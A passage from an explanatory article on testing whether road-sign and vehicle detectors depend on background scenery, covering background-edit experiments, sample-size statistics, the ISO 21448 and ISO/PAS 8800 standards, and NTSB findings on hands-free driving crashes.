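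An overall score can also hide differences between regions. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested classifiers on each of several regional datasets after leaving that dataset out of training. EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network, scored 93.7% on the whole benchmark, but 95.6% on the held-out Belgian signs and 85.5% on the held-out Mapillary signs. Sign designs and image quality also differ between these datasets, so the gap does not measure background influence.

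### Assessing a detector

An assessment can begin with the training data. If a small network can predict the class from images with the targets covered, the data contain a shortcut that a detector might learn. The cover must not reveal the class. Shaya covered every vehicle with a square of the same size, so that size could not identify the type, and trained another network on the square's position alone. That network reached 5.2% accuracy, slightly above chance and far below the 63.3% obtained from the background on the same benchmark.

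Attribution maps can then help identify what to edit. Because a map can miss something the detector depends on, the assessment should also include edits chosen without the maps, such as replacing the whole street.

The edits provide the main evidence, as long as control edits rule out image damage as the cause of missed signs. For each edit, the evaluator records whether the detector still reports the sign at the threshold used in practice. The test needs plenty of small, dark and blurred signs, because a detector can depend heavily on the scene and still pass on clear ones. The evaluator should also make the opposite edit, removing the sign and leaving the street. If the detector still reports a sign there, the scene alone is producing false detections.

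Evaluators should then split the results by kind of scene and include a larger share of unfamiliar scenes in the test set than occurs naturally. In a random sample of 1,000 signs from the example, only 50 would come from unfamiliar scenes. If the detector missed a quarter of those, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate would run from about 13% to 37%. With 500 such signs, it would narrow to about 21% to 29%.

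Misses and false alarms need separate counts because one can improve while the other gets worse, as happened when Zlotnikov and colleagues pasted objects into new scenes. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) studied car detectors that use LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. They set a limit on the average share of wrong detections among those the system accepts in each frame, counting a frame with no accepted detections as zero. A system that accepts nothing in 92% of frames and is always wrong in the rest would therefore average 8% and meet a limit of 10%. In their experiments, thresholds that still met the limit after conditions changed rejected most of the correct detections.

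A detector that passes a test at one site needs to be tested again at the next. Patel and Jung chose a threshold under one condition, applied it unchanged under another, and asked whether the data proved that the limit still held, proved that it did not, or were inconclusive. When they treated every frame as independent, the limit failed after some moves from near to distant cars, from clear weather to rain, and from one dataset and its detector to another. In rain, a standard measure of how well the system ranks correct detections above wrong ones did not fall, even though the threshold no longer worked. Rain and distance change the cars' appearance as well as the surroundings, so these results don't isolate the effect of background. But moving a detector from streets to car parks raises the same statistical problem.

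The amount of data required is easy to underestimate. If a test finds no failures at all among $n$ independent signs, it shows with error probability $\delta$ that the miss rate is at most $\alpha$ only if

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

For a limit of 10% and an error probability of 5%, this gives a minimum of 29 signs, and for a limit of 1% it gives a minimum of 299. A detector with a true miss rate of 5% would detect all 29 signs only about 23% of the time, so a good detector needs a larger test that allows some misses.

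The signs must also be independent. A camera that passes one sign records dozens of nearly identical frames, which count as little more than one observation. Patel and Jung counted recorded drives instead of frames and found that the well-known driving datasets KITTI and nuScenes had too few drives to show that any of their target limits was met.

### What driving-safety standards ask for

ISO 21448 is one of the two international documents that bear most directly on such tests. It covers hazards that arise when a driving function works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. Patel and Jung explain that it requires developers to evaluate how the system responds to "triggering conditions", the specific conditions in a scenario that set off a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. An unusual background that made a car miss a stop sign would seem to qualify. However, the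 standard's worked example of a statistical argument assumes a single environment and, according to Patel and Jung, does not state what holds in another.

The other document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), extends this approach to machine learning. It has sections on analysing datasets for safety, testing AI components and collecting data from vehicles in use. Its introduction says that applications vary too widely and the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements. Developers must instead build an argument for the safety of their own project. According to Patel and Jung, the document also requires developers to identify when an AI system meets its safety requirements for only part of its possible inputs, and to report this to those responsible for the larger system. A detector that works only in familiar streets would be such a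 case.

A developer could therefore use background edits as evidence in a safety argument, but these general provisions don't specify how many scenes to test or how large a drop in score is acceptable. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, this assumption is false for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions and hand control back to a driver. Without those error rates, an evaluator could find that misses rise from 10% to 25% in unfamiliar scenes and still have no agreed way to decide whether the car is safe enough.

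Research on ISO 21448 treats the choice of data as a safety matter. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) lists data collection that minimises bias among the requirements for learned perception, and describes one study that tested object detectors on scenarios chosen for their relevance to the standard.

### What crash investigations have found

None of the investigations described here has traced a failure to the influence of the background. The US National Transportation Safety Board came closest when it investigated two crashes in early 2024, in which Ford cars in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at night at over 70 miles per hour. Its report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), states that in the Philadelphia crash, the forward camera detected no threat. The system that combines camera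 and radar registered the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, but its confidence was 0, and automatic braking required 5.

The NTSB thinks this late detection probably came from the radar alone. Radar often picks up fixed structures such as overpasses as false obstacles, so manufacturers may delay or withhold emergency braking for a stationary object that only the radar has found. Region rejection involves a similar trade-off, since a rule that prevents false alarms from the background can also discard a real car. But the report doesn't establish why the camera missed the car, and darkness and speed are obvious possible causes besides the surroundings. In its probable cause statement, the NTSB focuses on the driver's impairment, distraction and overreliance on the system, and lists the car's speed as a contributing factor.

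These cars had done well in published tests, but those tests would not have revealed the problem. For a stopped vehicle ahead, the US government's automatic braking test went up to 25 miles per hour and the European test to about 50. A new US rule, which most new cars must meet by September 2029, requires braking systems to avoid a stopped vehicle at up to 62 miles per hour, by day and at night. According to the NTSB's description, these tests vary the speed, the light and the movement of the vehicle ahead, so a car could pass them without anyone checking whether a different roadside changes the result.

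A background explanation can easily gain acceptance, as an earlier crash shows. After a fatal collision between a Tesla and a white lorry trailer, Tesla suggested that the car had failed to distinguish the trailer from the sky. Popular Science's *Tesla's fatal crash can't be blamed on software errors* reports that the government's investigation pointed to a simpler explanation, that the braking system was built to prevent rear-end collisions and was not designed to work reliably when a vehicle crosses the car's path. The explanations offered for the false gun alert in Baltimore County are similarly untested.

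To test such an explanation, investigators would need the original images and the exact version of the detector, so they could change the background and rerun the detector. The Ford in Philadelphia had saved only three images from before the impact, one per second, at 120 by 160 pixels. In the other crash, in San Antonio, the module that should have stored the camera images and detections recorded nothing. The NTSB notes that US regulations do not require carmakers to record this kind of data.
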